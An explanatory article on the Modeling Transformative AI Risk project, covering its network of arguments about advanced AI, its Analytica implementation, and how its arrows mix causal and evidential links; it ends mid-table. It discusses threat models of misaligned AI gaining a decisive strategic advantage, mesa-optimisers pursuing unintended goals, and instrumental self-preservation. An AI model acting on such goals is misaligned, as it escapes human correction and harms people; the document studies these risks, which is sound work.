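# The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project: how its model mixes arguments with causes

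## The project, its predecessor map and its software

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) set out to draw the debate over catastrophic risk from advanced AI as one network of connected questions, and then to calculate probabilities from that network. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world on a very large scale, whether through explosive economic growth or destruction. Researchers from several institutions published the network in a series of online posts in 2021, then published a summary report in June 2022.

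People worry about an AI catastrophe for different reasons, and their critics reject different premises. Some arguments rely on analogies with human evolution or on trends in the price of computing. Others depend on guesses about how companies will behave, or on theoretical claims about what intelligence is. Many share unstated assumptions. The MTAIR team wanted each disputed assumption to have its own place in a diagram, with arrows to whatever depended on it, so that two people who disagreed about the outcome could trace their disagreement to the assumptions behind it.

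Such a diagram has to include very different things. One node in MTAIR stands for the computing power that a project could afford in a given year, another for a claim about the brain, and another for how much to trust one forecasting method over its rivals. The main question MTAIR raises is whether a single calculation can sensibly run through all of them.

The team divided the work into two phases. In the qualitative phase, it read the literature, consulted outside researchers and drew the map. In the quantitative phase, it would add data and experts' probabilities, which users could replace with their own. The finished model could then give a rough probability that, for example, transformative AI arrives by a certain date or a particular safety approach prevents a catastrophe. When the posts began, the map was well advanced but the quantitative phase was still largely a plan. The team therefore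 published mostly the model's structure and explanations of it, with very few estimates.

### The 2019 map

MTAIR grew out of a diagram, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends, or at least to try. Shah was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which announced the map in *Rohin Shah Publishes "Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment"* (2019).

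The map had boxes for hypotheses, arguments, research approaches and scenarios in which things go wrong. The fifteen hypotheses were all phrased as questions, including whether current machine-learning methods scale up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether capabilities will jump suddenly on the way to AGI or after it, and whether the first AGI will behave like a single goal-directed agent. AGI here means a system that at least matches any human at almost every economically relevant cognitive task.

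Arrows ran from a hypothesis to whatever it favoured or disfavoured. Some were labelled Yes, No or Defer, with a line of reasoning alongside. The question about agents, for example, needs all three labels. Someone who answers yes has reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction and to want something close to proof of its safety, while someone who answers no can consider less demanding approaches. Some researchers find the notion of agency too confused to answer either way, so they would defer the question. Cottier and Shah warned that their arrows meant "flows of evidence or soft relations", not logical implication. They also told readers not to follow an arrow blindly if they disagreed with the reasoning beside it.

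That looseness suits a map for discussion, but it causes trouble for anyone who wants to calculate with it. One reader asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to a scenario in which humans lose out economically, rather than somewhere else. One of the mapmakers, replying some months on, was no longer certain of the original reason and said that the link the reader had expected was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". In October 2021 another reader, who had begun to rebuild the map in a belief-network program to put numbers on it, listed more arrows that seemed to be missing. For instance, no arrow led from the possibility that machine learning scales to AGI to a world with many powerful AIs. In a probability network, a missing arrow means that one variable has no direct bearing on the other, even if the mapmakers left the arrow out only to save space.

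The map also left out deliberate misuse, focusing on accidents, and it did not address when AGI might arrive. When a reader brought up timing, Cottier replied that other people were preparing detailed work on timelines, sudden jumps in capability, paths to AGI and the nature of intelligence. MTAIR covered all four, added more recent research, and aimed to turn the informal drawing into a model that could accept explicit probabilities.

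### People, money and dates

The project began at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" APL funded it for one year. The APL team had seven members, including Aryeh Englander, and worked with nine outside volunteers. The volunteers included Cottier; David Manheim, who holds a doctorate in public policy and decision theory; and Daniel Eth of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. Eth, Manheim and Englander led the project.

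APL declined to fund a second year. Manheim then obtained $80,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid out that round of grants in April 2021. In his application, he promised a refined model, a series of posts, and elicitations, which are structured procedures for obtaining experts' judgements. He said the team would publish the results "along with an interactive probabilistic model". Oliver Habryka, who explained the grant in the fund's *May 2021* (2021), trusted Manheim's judgement but found the project rather high-level and vague, and was hesitant about such an unfocused proposal from such a large team. He guessed that the money would give some promising researchers time to think about AI risk without many constraints. Eth was a guest manager at the fund that round but did not vote on the grant. Eth's salary came from FHI, and Englander had a grant from the Johns Hopkins Institute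 for Assured Autonomy.

The series of eight posts appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Its index page, Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), is dated 28 July 2021, and the introduction followed on 16 August. Manheim and Englander wrote the introduction, Issa Rice and Sammy Martin the post on analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, and Eth the post on paths to advanced AI. Martin and Eth covered the speed of progress after advanced AI is reached. Cottier wrote the posts on learned optimisation and safety research, then joined Eth and Martin for one on failure modes. Manheim wrote the last post, on the plans for elicitation. The team asked for criticism throughout and counted readers' comments as a form of expert input.

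Sam Clarke, Cottier, Englander, Eth, Manheim, Martin and Rice wrote the summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, dated 19 June 2022. It covers the same topics as the posts and describes an "initial software-based implementation" that can accept probability estimates.

### How Analytica works

The team built its network in Analytica, a program from the company Lumina for building quantitative models as diagrams. Boxes represent variables, and arrows show how they influence each other. Each box has a definition, which may be a number, a probability distribution or a formula that uses the boxes with arrows leading to it.

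In MTAIR's diagrams, an oval or a rounded rectangle with an ordinary outline is a variable node, which represents a hypothesis, a disputed point or some other quantity of interest. A rounded rectangle with a bold outline is a module, a sub-model with its own nodes and arrows. Lumina's *Simple influence diagram* explains that modules make the model a hierarchy, and that double-clicking one opens its contents as a new diagram. The Hardware Progression module, for example, contains diagrams of budgets and of costs, and supplies the rest of the model with the computing power available in each year.

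Small squares stand for AND, OR and NOT. An OR square can join several routes to advanced AI, any one of which is enough, and an AND square can join the software and hardware that a single route needs. Colours help the reader group nodes but don't affect the calculation.

A node often matters in more than one module, so the modeller can place an alias of it in another module. An alias is a copy that links back to the original, and Analytica prints its name in italics. According to Analytica's *Alias nodes*, the alias shows arrows to its neighbours in the new module just as the original would. Aliases also explain why some arrows between modules in the MTAIR diagrams point both ways although the network has no loops. Suppose that variable A in module 1 influences variable B in module 2, and that module 1 also contains an alias of a node from module 2. Analytica draws one arrowhead for the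 influence and another for the alias, but the influence runs only from A to B.

The model's network handles feedback badly because it cannot contain loops. For example, early AI could raise economic output, which would pay for more computing power and so for better AI. The team listed this example among the effects that its model did not capture.

Analytica calculates by Monte Carlo sampling. For a node such as the year in which today's steady fall in the price of computing ends, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and uses the node's cumulative distribution to convert it into a year, as Analytica's *Monte Carlo and probabilistic simulation* explains. It does the same for every other uncertain node and works through the formulas downstream, which produces one simulated history with one outcome. The program repeats this many times and stores each uncertain value as a list of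 samples, one per run, as Analytica's *Probabilistic calculation* describes. If a catastrophe occurs in 120 of 1,000 runs, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 12 per cent.

### A network with two nodes

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows without loops. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. Let A be "advanced AI acts as an agent" and B be "it tries to modify itself or design successors". One of the MTAIR team's examples is that whether A is true bears on whether B is. Suppose that A has a probability of 0.6 and that B has the following table (the numbers are invented).

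| If A is | Probability that B is true | Probability that B is false |
|---|---|---|
| true | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| false | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The probability of B is then

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

In a larger network, the probability of any complete combination of values is also the product of one entry from each variable's table.

The table also helps explain what a crux is, namely a point of disagreement whose resolution would change someone's conclusion. Suppose a funder will pay for research on self-modifying AI only if B has a probability of at least 0.3. The funder doubts that AI will act as an agent and gives A a probability of 0.1, which makes the probability of B 0.14, so the research gets no money. Proof that A is true would raise the probability of B to 0.5 and change the decision, so A is a crux for this funder. If B had the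 same probability in both rows of the table, learning about A could not change the decision.

In principle, inference can also run against the direction of the arrow. Someone who learned that B was true could use Bayes's rule to raise the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.30 / 0.34, or about 0.88. A diagram made of such tables is a discrete Bayesian network, according to Analytica's documentation, but the program's built-in Monte Carlo method does not perform this backward, "diagnostic" inference. An MTAIR user can change an assumption and see how the outcomes change, but would need another method to enter an outcome and see which assumptions it supports.

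### The top-level diagram

The diagram at the top of the hierarchy reads roughly from left to right, and most of its boxes are modules. Much of it depends on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team defined as machines that can perform, individually or together, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or that can learn to do so quickly by human standards. The team avoided the terms "human-level" AI and AGI because many people associate them with assumptions about the nature of intelligence. Managers, scientists and company founders all do economically relevant work, so HLMI has to cope with unpredictable physical and social situations. The team regarded HLMI as a forerunner and likely cause of transformative AI.

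The blue input modules on the left cover neuroscience, hardware, the progress and requirements of AI, and a possible race to HLMI. A further module, Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence, contains arguments that bear on how soon HLMI might come and how fast it might improve. Many of these arguments draw on human evolution.

These inputs lead to the mainly orange modules in the middle. Some cover how HLMI arrives, and others cover takeoff, which is the growth of AI capability around and after that point, including whether it comes in a sudden jump. Another covers mesa-optimisation, in which a training process produces a system that is itself an optimiser and may pursue a different goal. Cottier and Shah illustrated this with natural selection, which favoured reproductive success and produced humans, who often pursue pleasure at the expense of reproduction.

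Green modules along the top of the diagram represent safety agendas, which are programmes of research. A node among them, called Investment, represents the decision about which research to fund, according to *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study from the maker of the Analytica software. A decision-maker can choose this but can only estimate most of what the diagram covers.

The conditions for failure, in yellow, and the failures, in red, are at the bottom right. Two orange modules represent ways to avoid a misaligned HLMI. The first is that developers could align it ahead of time, which requires outer alignment (specifying the right objective), inner alignment (making sure the trained system pursues it) and perhaps foundational research. The second is that they could correct course as they go, for instance by building HLMI that is corrigible, meaning that it helps people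 find and fix its errors.

The red modules are the model's main outputs. Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI covers cases in which one system or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world and causes an existential catastrophe. Loss of Control covers creeping failures, including those in which nobody gains such an advantage. The two-node example is part of a path that leads to these outputs. If AI can successfully modify itself or design successors, a very fast takeoff becomes more plausible, which changes the probability of catastrophe. The arrows along such a path follow the direction of inference, which may differ from the direction of cause.

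### What outsiders could obtain

Anyone can read the posts and the summary report, but the working model was harder to get. The team hoped to release its files once the series was complete, publicly or at least on request. Editing the full model would still require a paid Analytica licence. One reader proposed an interactive website where people could expand parts of the graph and enter their own numbers. A team member replied that the model could already do this and had a dashboard for it. The posts had not shown the dashboard, the team member said, because they focused on the qualitative phase. Some nodes still lacked descriptions, and the team had found Analytica's web version too clunky and buggy to use.

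Another reader asked whether the model was available and was told that it was available privately. Someone else asked for a link to the expandable graph or, failing that, an image with legible nodes, after finding neither in the posts or the 2022 report. No public release of the files seems to have followed, so outsiders can study the 2021 network's structure in the published diagrams and text but cannot run it.

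Readers can run a later, smaller model, with roughly 150 objects, in a web browser. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) presented it as part of MTAIR; Lonnie Chrisman is Lumina's chief technology officer. The model adapts a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who split the risk from power-seeking AI into six propositions and multiplied their probabilities. In the discussion under the article, "the MTAIR model" means this one, so a reader who finds that name online may be looking at Carlsmith's six propositions rather than the 2021 network.

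## What the arrows and nodes mean

An arrow from node A to node B in MTAIR means that learning about A gives a reason to revise the estimated probability of B, whether or not A causes B. Some arrows do run from causes to effects, but the team drew them because knowing the cause helps to estimate the effect. Martin and Eth repeated the rule in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), their post on what happens around the arrival of HLMI, where they wrote that the network is "not a causal model per se".

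Max Henrion, who created the Analytica software, reads arrows the same way. In *What is an influence diagram?*, he explains that an arrow from A to B means that knowing A would directly affect what we believe or expect about B. The arrow may stand for a cause, but it need not. But some people call Bayesian networks "causal networks", according to Analytica's *Bayes nets and probabilistic belief networks*, notably Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory.

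For example, one arrow in the takeoff part of MTAIR runs from the date when HLMI arrives to the number of breakthroughs researchers still need to build it. The causation goes the other way, since HLMI will take longer if more breakthroughs remain. But someone who believes on other grounds that HLMI is five years away can reasonably infer that few breakthroughs are left. Martin and Eth told readers not to worry if this felt "backwards".

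Analytica left little choice about the arrow's direction. It calculates only forwards along the arrows, so for the estimate of breakthroughs to depend on the date, the arrow has to start at the date. Because the network can't contain loops, the date can't also depend on the number of breakthroughs. Changing that number to "few" therefore changes the probability of a sudden jump in capability but not the arrival date, even though having few breakthroughs left is an obvious reason to expect HLMI sooner.

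### What a network assumes about probability

The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows leading straight to it. Suppose that a Bayesian network has n variables and that x1, …, xn are values they could take. The probability of that whole combination is

P(x1, …, xn) = ∏ P(xi | parents of xi).

The bar means "given", and ∏ means that we multiply the terms for all the variables. A variable without parents contributes its plain probability.

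The formula is a shortened version of one that holds for any variables. The rules of probability let us put the variables in any order and write their joint probability as P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × P(x3 | x1, x2) and so on, with each variable conditional on all the earlier ones. A network drops from each variable's term the earlier variables that aren't its parents. This is valid only if the dropped variables add no information about it once we know its parents, so the modeller makes an assumption by leaving out an arrow.

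A reader asked the MTAIR team whether its graph, with probabilities added, would be a Bayesian network. A team member thought not, because Analytica allows almost any formula in a node, while Bayesian networks require strong independence assumptions. A wrong assumption, the team member said, can force the modeller to redo large parts of the network. Missing arrows can still do harm in Analytica, because if each node's formula uses only the node's parents and its own independent random draw, the simulated histories follow the product above, however complicated the formula.

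An arrow's direction can matter much less than its presence. Suppose the probability of a storm is 0.3, and a barometer reads low with probability 0.9 if there is a storm and 0.2 if there isn't. These three numbers fix the probability of every combination of weather and barometer reading.

| | Low reading | Normal reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| No storm | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
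| Total | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

We have drawn the arrow from the storm to the barometer. To draw it the other way, we would need the probability of a low reading, which is 0.41, and the probability of a storm given each reading. The probability of a storm is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66, given a low reading and 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05, given a normal one. Multiplying these gives the same table, so we could not use a record of past weather, however long, to choose between the two drawings.

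With three variables, direction sometimes matters. In the chain X → Y → Z, X has no bearing on Z for someone who already knows Y. The same is true if we reverse both arrows, or if both start at Y. But if X and Z both point to Y, they are independent until someone learns Y. For example, rain and a sprinkler can each wet a lawn. Someone who finds the lawn wet and then hears that it didn't rain will suspect the sprinkler. Data can therefore rule out some directions and leave others open. Tetrad is a program that searches data for causal structure. When different runs link the same two variables but orient the arrow differently, its *Interpreting Results* advises analysts to report the link and "refrain from asserting a causal direction". MTAIR's arrows came mostly from reading and discussion, so its users have even less reason to treat an arrow's direction as a finding about causes.

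### Seeing and doing

P(Y | X) is the probability of Y for someone who learns that X is true, whereas P(Y | do(X)), in Pearl's notation, is the probability of Y if someone acts to make X true.

A person who sees the barometer reading low should raise the probability of a storm from 0.3 to about 0.66. If they instead open the case and force the needle down, the weather no longer affects the reading, so the reading is no longer evidence about the weather and the probability stays at 0.3. In symbols, P(storm | low) ≈ 0.66, but P(storm | do(low)) = 0.3.

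To calculate the effect of an action in a causal model, we delete the arrows into the variable that someone sets, fix its value, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In the formula, this removes the variable's own term from the product. If the arrow runs from storm to barometer, setting the barometer leaves the storm's probability at 0.3. If the arrow runs from barometer to storm, there is nothing to delete, and the same procedure gives 0.66, which would mean that moving the needle changes the chance of a storm. The two drawings give the same probabilities for everything we could observe, but different ones for what would happen if someone acted. To choose between them, we have to know how barometers work, which the table doesn't tell us.

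Seeing that something has happened and making it happen sometimes lead to the same probabilities. If someone could produce a storm at will, our little model would give a low reading a probability of 0.9, the same as if the storm had come by itself. But that result depends on the model having the right causes. In reality, falling air pressure moves the needle and helps to bring the storm, so a better model would have a node for pressure with arrows to both. In that model, a storm that someone produced without changing the pressure wouldn't move the needle.

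Like the arrow from the barometer to the storm, MTAIR's arrow from the date of HLMI to the remaining breakthroughs supports a prediction without showing a cause. Someone who learns the date can use the arrow to estimate the remaining breakthroughs, but reading it as causal would wrongly suggest that delaying HLMI adds to the scientific work needed to build it.

Causal and evidential arrows often meet at the same node. Cottier's *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (2021) covers the module on mesa-optimisation, where an important node is whether HLMI will contain a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser. One arrow into this node comes from whether developers use a training process that searches for a learned algorithm, as deep learning does but whole-brain emulation does not. This arrow is causal, because developers could change the outcome by building HLMI differently. Another arrow comes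 from analogies, including firms within economies and humans under natural selection. It is evidential, because abolishing firms would remove an analogy without changing future AI. Readers can't tell from how the diagram draws the two arrows which is causal and which is evidential.

### Three kinds of node

Like the arrows, the nodes are of different kinds. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* describes the network's contents as hypotheses, uncertainties and disagreements, but one node can easily be all three, so it is more useful to sort the nodes by what would make an answer to the question they raise right. The labels below are not MTAIR's own, and its diagrams use the same shapes throughout.

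A state node is about an event, condition or quantity that we could observe or measure at some point in the future of AI. A claim node is about whether a general or theoretical proposition is true. A weighting node is about how much to trust a method, source or model. To classify a node, we can ask whether observing the world on a particular date could settle the matter it describes, whether anyone could change that matter, and whether it would exist if nobody were forecasting.

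The computing power available to an AI project in 2030 is a state. It will exist whether or not anybody forecasts it, someone could measure it by the end of that year, and companies and governments can raise or lower it in the meantime. The uniformity of the human neocortex, the brain's outer layer, is a claim. The neocortex either is uniform or isn't, and neuroscientists may one day find out which, but nobody can make it uniform by deciding to. The weight that an analyst gives to extrapolating trends, relative to other ways of forecasting HLMI, exists only because people make forecasts. The analyst can change it without changing when HLMI arrives.

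| MTAIR node | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available for an HLMI project | State | People can measure it in any given year and can act to change it. |
| Timeline to HLMI | State | The arrival of HLMI would settle it. |
| HLMI contains a mesa-optimiser | State | People could examine the finished system, provided they agreed on the definition. |
| Number of remaining breakthroughs | State, with difficulty | History could supply the count, but only after someone defines a breakthrough. |
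| The human neocortex is uniform | Claim | It is already true or false, and no action will alter it. |
| Hard paths hypothesis | Claim | It holds that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence. |
| Corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction | Claim, with difficulty | It is about correctable AI systems in general, though developers choose which ones to build. |
| Strength of the instrumental convergence thesis | Claim or weighting | "Strength" could mean how widely the thesis holds or how convincing it is. |
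| Argument for mesa-optimisation | Mixed | Its inputs include both a theoretical claim and a fact about future training. |
| Reduction factor due to research on objective robustness | State, with difficulty | It is an effect of research, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. |
| Weighting of different methods of forecasting timelines | Weighting | It changes the forecast and leaves the date alone. |
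| Reliability of long-term forecasting | Weighting | It measures trust in the model's conclusions. |

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently capable, rational agents will tend to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves, whatever their final goals are. MTAIR has one node for how strong the thesis is in general and another for how far HLMI will meet its conditions. The split is good by the tests above. Engineers can't change whether the thesis is true, but they may be able to build a system to which it doesn't apply, so the node about HLMI is a state. The node about strength is harder to classify. It is a claim about agents if it means the share of capable agents that would seek resources, but a weight if it means how persuasive an analyst finds the reasoning. Two experts who both enter 0.7 could therefore mean different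 things.

A similar split would help with corrigibility. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has claimed that an agent that starts out corrigible enough will usually become more corrigible and less harmful over time. Developers could then start with an agent that is roughly right and end up with a safe one. This is a claim about such agents in general, and developers can't change whether it is true. But if only some designs drift towards safety, then whether the first HLMI does so is a state, because it depends partly on which design its developers choose.

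The node "Argument for mesa-optimisation" represents a line of reasoning, so its probability is hard to interpret. One input is whether systems that search for solutions are more efficient than collections of highly tuned algorithms. Another is whether the training task will be generic, like predicting the next word in a large body of text. A third groups the tendencies of the training method. A value of 0.7 for the node might mean that the premises are probably true, or that they support the conclusion well. It can't simply mean that the conclusion is probably true, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

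Nodes of this sort also make it easy to count evidence twice. Cottier mentions GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, when discussing generic training tasks, because it learned to do new tasks from a few examples after being trained only to predict text. The same ability appears again among the analogies, as a possible sign that today's systems already contain mesa-optimisers. Both routes lead to the same node. In a network of causes and effects, a modeller would normally give a shared cause its own node and draw two arrows from it. Here the shared evidence has no node, so whoever supplies the numbers has to remember the overlap.

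A reduction factor poses the opposite problem. It looks like a weight because it multiplies another quantity in the module, but it represents the effect of safety research on the AI systems that people build. If the research works, it will change those systems whether or not anyone runs the model.

The team itself drew a distinction close to the one between claims and states. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2021), Manheim separated fundamental differences between experts from quantitative differences in their empirical estimates. Disagreement over the year in which superintelligence will arrive is quantitative. The fundamental positions include "AI will be aligned by default" and "Vanishingly few potential AIs are aligned". But events could settle the first of these, at least for the systems that people actually build. The second also covers countless systems that nobody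 will ever build, so people could go on disputing it even after the first HLMI had behaved perfectly. Manheim sorted disagreements by how deep they go, which is useful for interviewing experts but doesn't show what would settle them.

Manheim also gave the clearest account of weighting nodes, calling them "meta-uncertainties". These are things a rational decision-maker should consider when using the model but that don't correspond to any specific question in it. The team planned to include the reliability of long-term forecasting, the reliability of expert elicitation, doubts about the model's structure, cognitive biases and unknown unknowns. Someone who thought long-term forecasting was very unreliable could then lower their confidence in all the model's conclusions.

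That advice is sensible but incomplete, because a user who discounts the model also needs an estimate from somewhere else. Suppose the model gives a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and a user trusts it only halfway. The user's probability is then 0.5 × 0.30 plus 0.5 times whatever the user would believe without the model. If that belief is 2 per cent, the result is 16 per cent, and if it is 80 per cent, the result is 55 per cent. Distrust alone therefore doesn't make the estimated risk lower or higher.

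### Can one calculation run through them all?

There is a good case that a person can assign a probability to any proposition that is either true or false, whether it is about next year's chips, the human brain or the behaviour of all possible agents. In the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, a probability is a person's degree of belief, or credence, and the same rules apply to credences in all such propositions. The usual argument for obeying these rules is that if someone's credences break them, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together guarantee a loss.

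We can also read weights as ordinary probabilities. Suppose an analyst gives one forecasting method a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the methods give a 50 and a 20 per cent chance of HLMI by some date. If the weights are the analyst's credences that each method is the right one to rely on, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38 per cent.

Manheim also argued on practical grounds that people who make decisions about AI already act as if they had assigned probabilities to these questions, and that unresolved debates are one form of the uncertainty they face. A funder who left the instrumental convergence thesis out of the calculation would still be relying on some unwritten view of it. A network that mixes states, claims and weights can therefore be coherent as a record of what one person believes, and MTAIR's rule about arrows requires no more than that.

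The argument assumes that each node expresses a definite proposition. Two people can't bet on whether the neocortex is uniform until they agree how much variation would count against it. Asking for a timeline to HLMI is unhelpful, Manheim wrote, if respondents understand the term differently or reject the concept, and researchers who say whether mesa-optimisers will emerge may not be answering the same question. He thought some debates in the field were impossible to resolve even in theory. A credence about such a debate may reflect little more than a person's attitude towards the wording.

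Claims close to mathematics raise a further problem, because the rules of probability require certainty about every logical truth. Given exact definitions of an agent and its goals, it may be possible to prove or disprove that most goals favour acquiring resources. If so, a perfectly coherent person would already know the answer. An expert who says 0.6 has not finished the reasoning, and the argument about bets gives little guidance on what the number should be.

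Coherence is also a property of one person's beliefs, and MTAIR was meant to combine the beliefs of many. Suppose two experts each regard two claims as independent. One gives each claim a probability of 0.8, and the other gives each 0.2. Their probabilities that both claims are true are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. If we instead average their answers node by node, each claim gets 0.5, and a network with no arrow between the claims gives 0.25 for both being true. That network represents beliefs that neither expert holds, and its result differs from the average of theirs. An analyst could avoid this by keeping the experts' answers separate until the end, or by adding a node for which expert is right.

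The defence also doesn't require single probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepted that experts' subjective judgement may be the best evidence available, but argued that analysts can ask for it in forms other than probabilities. A credence of 0.5 can come from long experience with a fair coin or from knowing nothing at all. Manheim considered several ways to preserve this difference, including imprecise probabilities, which replace the single number with a range. For simplicity, he expected the model to use distributions over probability estimates.

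The largest omission concerns action. Henrion distinguishes a decision, which somebody makes, from a chance variable, which nobody can control directly. In MTAIR, investment affects the year by which a safety research programme has made enough progress. To calculate the effect of funding the programme, one has to follow the arrows from investment to catastrophe, and each arrow has to describe what changes when someone acts. Credences about brains or the history of evolution can safely influence nodes along this path, since funding won't alter those credences. But if an arrow on the path runs from evidence to what it is evidence for, the calculated benefit of funding can be wrong even though every credence in the network is coherent.

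## How claims about evolution, brains and machine learning become evidence

In MTAIR's module on analogies and general priors, almost every arrow runs from a piece of evidence to the claim it supports. Nobody can study HLMI yet, so people who argue about it draw on cases they know better, such as human evolution or recent machine learning. The module uses these comparisons to answer four questions about intelligence, and the parts of the model on timelines and takeoff rely on the answers.

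Two of the questions concern "marginal intelligence improvements", the next small steps up in ability. The first is whether these steps are difficult around the level of HLMI. The second is whether they become "strongly increasingly difficult" beyond it, meaning that the difficulty grows exponentially or faster. The answers can differ, since the first step up from HLMI might take researchers only a month while each later step takes twice as long as the one before. The module's other outputs are whether intelligence has an upper limit not far above the human level, and whether progress depends mainly on the intelligence already available or on outside factors, such as experiments that nobody can speed up.

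Rice and Martin, who described the module, chose the difficulty of further improvements because it seemed to underlie a long-running disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of AI catastrophe, thinks human evolution produced huge gains in ability under constant selection for intelligence, and expects AI to leap ahead in one place. Christiano rejects that reading of evolution and expects continuous, widespread progress. To draw conclusions about AI from evolution, each needs a further, unstated belief about how AI progress works. Rice and Martin took this to be a belief about how hard further improvements are.

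### Five areas of analogy

The evolutionary claims concern hominins, the species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. Their intelligence seems to have risen much faster than that of earlier primates. One claim is that hominins did not face hugely more selection pressure for intelligence than their ancestors did. If so, the fast rise suggests that gains in intelligence weren't getting harder. If selection for intelligence instead went from weak to very strong, the fast rise is little evidence about difficulty. Another claim is that intelligence accelerated on the way to *Homo sapiens*, which would be surprising if each gain near the human level was much harder than the last. But the comparison with AI is loose. For example, language came late in human evolution, while developers have trained AI on language from a much earlier stage.

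For machine learning, the team's main example was GPT-3, which could write a working app from a short prompt although nobody had built a representation of apps into it. Some people concluded that simple models gain general abilities quickly as they grow. A broader claim is that the success of neural networks shows that the basic algorithms of intelligence are simpler than they seemed.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a test that could provide evidence against easy improvements. If machine learning advanced in a few large leaps, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. In most disciplines, citations follow nearly the same distribution once we divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year, and Hanson expected machine learning to look much the same. He conceded that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, in which case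 the distribution would be the same however large the leaps were.

Human culture and history supply arguments about organisation. Yudkowsky has argued that the scientific method was an insight about organisation that suddenly gave people much more control over nature, and that AI could make similar leaps. He also pointed out that human scientists have to communicate in slow, imprecise language, which AI systems could avoid. But Rice and Martin noted that early, fairly unintelligent AI systems avoid these limitations too, so AI may have used up these gains before it reaches HLMI.

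The history of AI area rests mainly on the "bitter lesson", from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The lesson is that general methods that exploit more computing power have, in the long run, beaten methods that build in human knowledge. It applies beyond machine learning, since chess programs also succeeded through deep and fairly brute-force search. If the lesson holds in general, developers may be able to keep making AI more capable by adding computing power and data.

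Several arguments about the brain start from the possibility that its design is simple. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, which seems to leave little room for a complicated design. A reader objected that the environment could supply much of the missing information. A team member replied that the genome argument was in the model only as a potential crux, and that including it wasn't an endorsement.

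The claim that the neocortex is uniform supports the same conclusion. *Towards Machine Intelligence* (Rocki, 2016) traces theories of a single learning algorithm to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has six layers, arranged in vertical columns that repeat across it. If one simple algorithm runs the whole neocortex, other simple algorithms may also produce high intelligence when scaled up. The evidence against uniformity is that regions of the brain have different functions and sit in the same places in different people. But neurons can also take on new functions. Experimenters have redirected nerves from ferrets' eyes to a part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and some blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues appear to use regions normally devoted to sight.

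Another argument is that people with the same basic brain design differ greatly in scientific ability, and that some drugs can improve thinking. If humans were already at a peak, such crude changes should almost always make them worse. After publishing the module, the team said it should also have included the claim that the human brain is a scaled-up version of a more generic primate or mammalian brain.

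### General priors and the other two outputs

The general priors are beliefs about intelligence that people bring to the analogies. They include beliefs about whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea, whether we can rank animal species by it, and how much factors other than intelligence limit what an agent can do. These beliefs affect the difficulty outputs, but they matter most for the outputs on limits and bottlenecks, either of which could rule out an intelligence explosion.

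François Chollet, an AI researcher, denies that such an explosion is possible. He thinks intelligence always belongs to a particular body, environment and set of problems. Human brains come with built-in expectations about hands, mouths and eyes, so improving the brain alone would be like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. The researcher Ben Garfinkel makes the milder argument that progress in applied science requires many different tasks. To make better computer chips, people have to design them, build factories and obtain materials. Even purely digital minds could face a bottleneck, because every other computer would seem a million times slower to a brain emulation that ran a million times faster.

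Anyone collecting probabilities for these outputs would have to word the questions carefully. If previous intelligence is the bottleneck, smarter AI can relieve it, so *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats this as a condition for explosive growth through better software. But Rice and Martin listed the same possibility among the reasons to doubt an explosion. They also worded the output on limits in two opposite ways, once as a limit "far above HLMI" and once as a limit not significantly above humans, so an expert's 0.8 for one version would mean about 0.2 for the other.

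One rule behind the limit output is also doubtful. If minds can't be compared by general intelligence at all, the team treated that as, in effect, a limit near the human level. But if there is no scale, it is odd to say it stops just above us. Someone who rejects the concept of general intelligence might also reject the question of where its limit lies.

### From a claim to a probability

For the two difficulty outputs, the team used a naive Bayes classifier, a standard method for sorting cases into classes by their features. The classes here are worlds where improvements are easy and worlds where they are hard, and the features are the claims about analogies. Each claim needs two probabilities, called likelihoods: how probable it is if improvements are easy, and how probable it is if they are hard. For claims c1, …, cn that turn out to be true,

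P(easy | c1, …, cn) = P(easy) × ∏ P(ci | easy) / [P(easy) × ∏ P(ci | easy) + P(hard) × ∏ P(ci | hard)].

Suppose the probability that improvements are easy is 0.5 before anyone considers the brain, and the probability that the neocortex is uniform is 0.6 if improvements are easy and 0.4 if they are hard. These numbers are invented. Multiplying gives the following table.

| | Neocortex uniform | Neocortex not uniform | Total |
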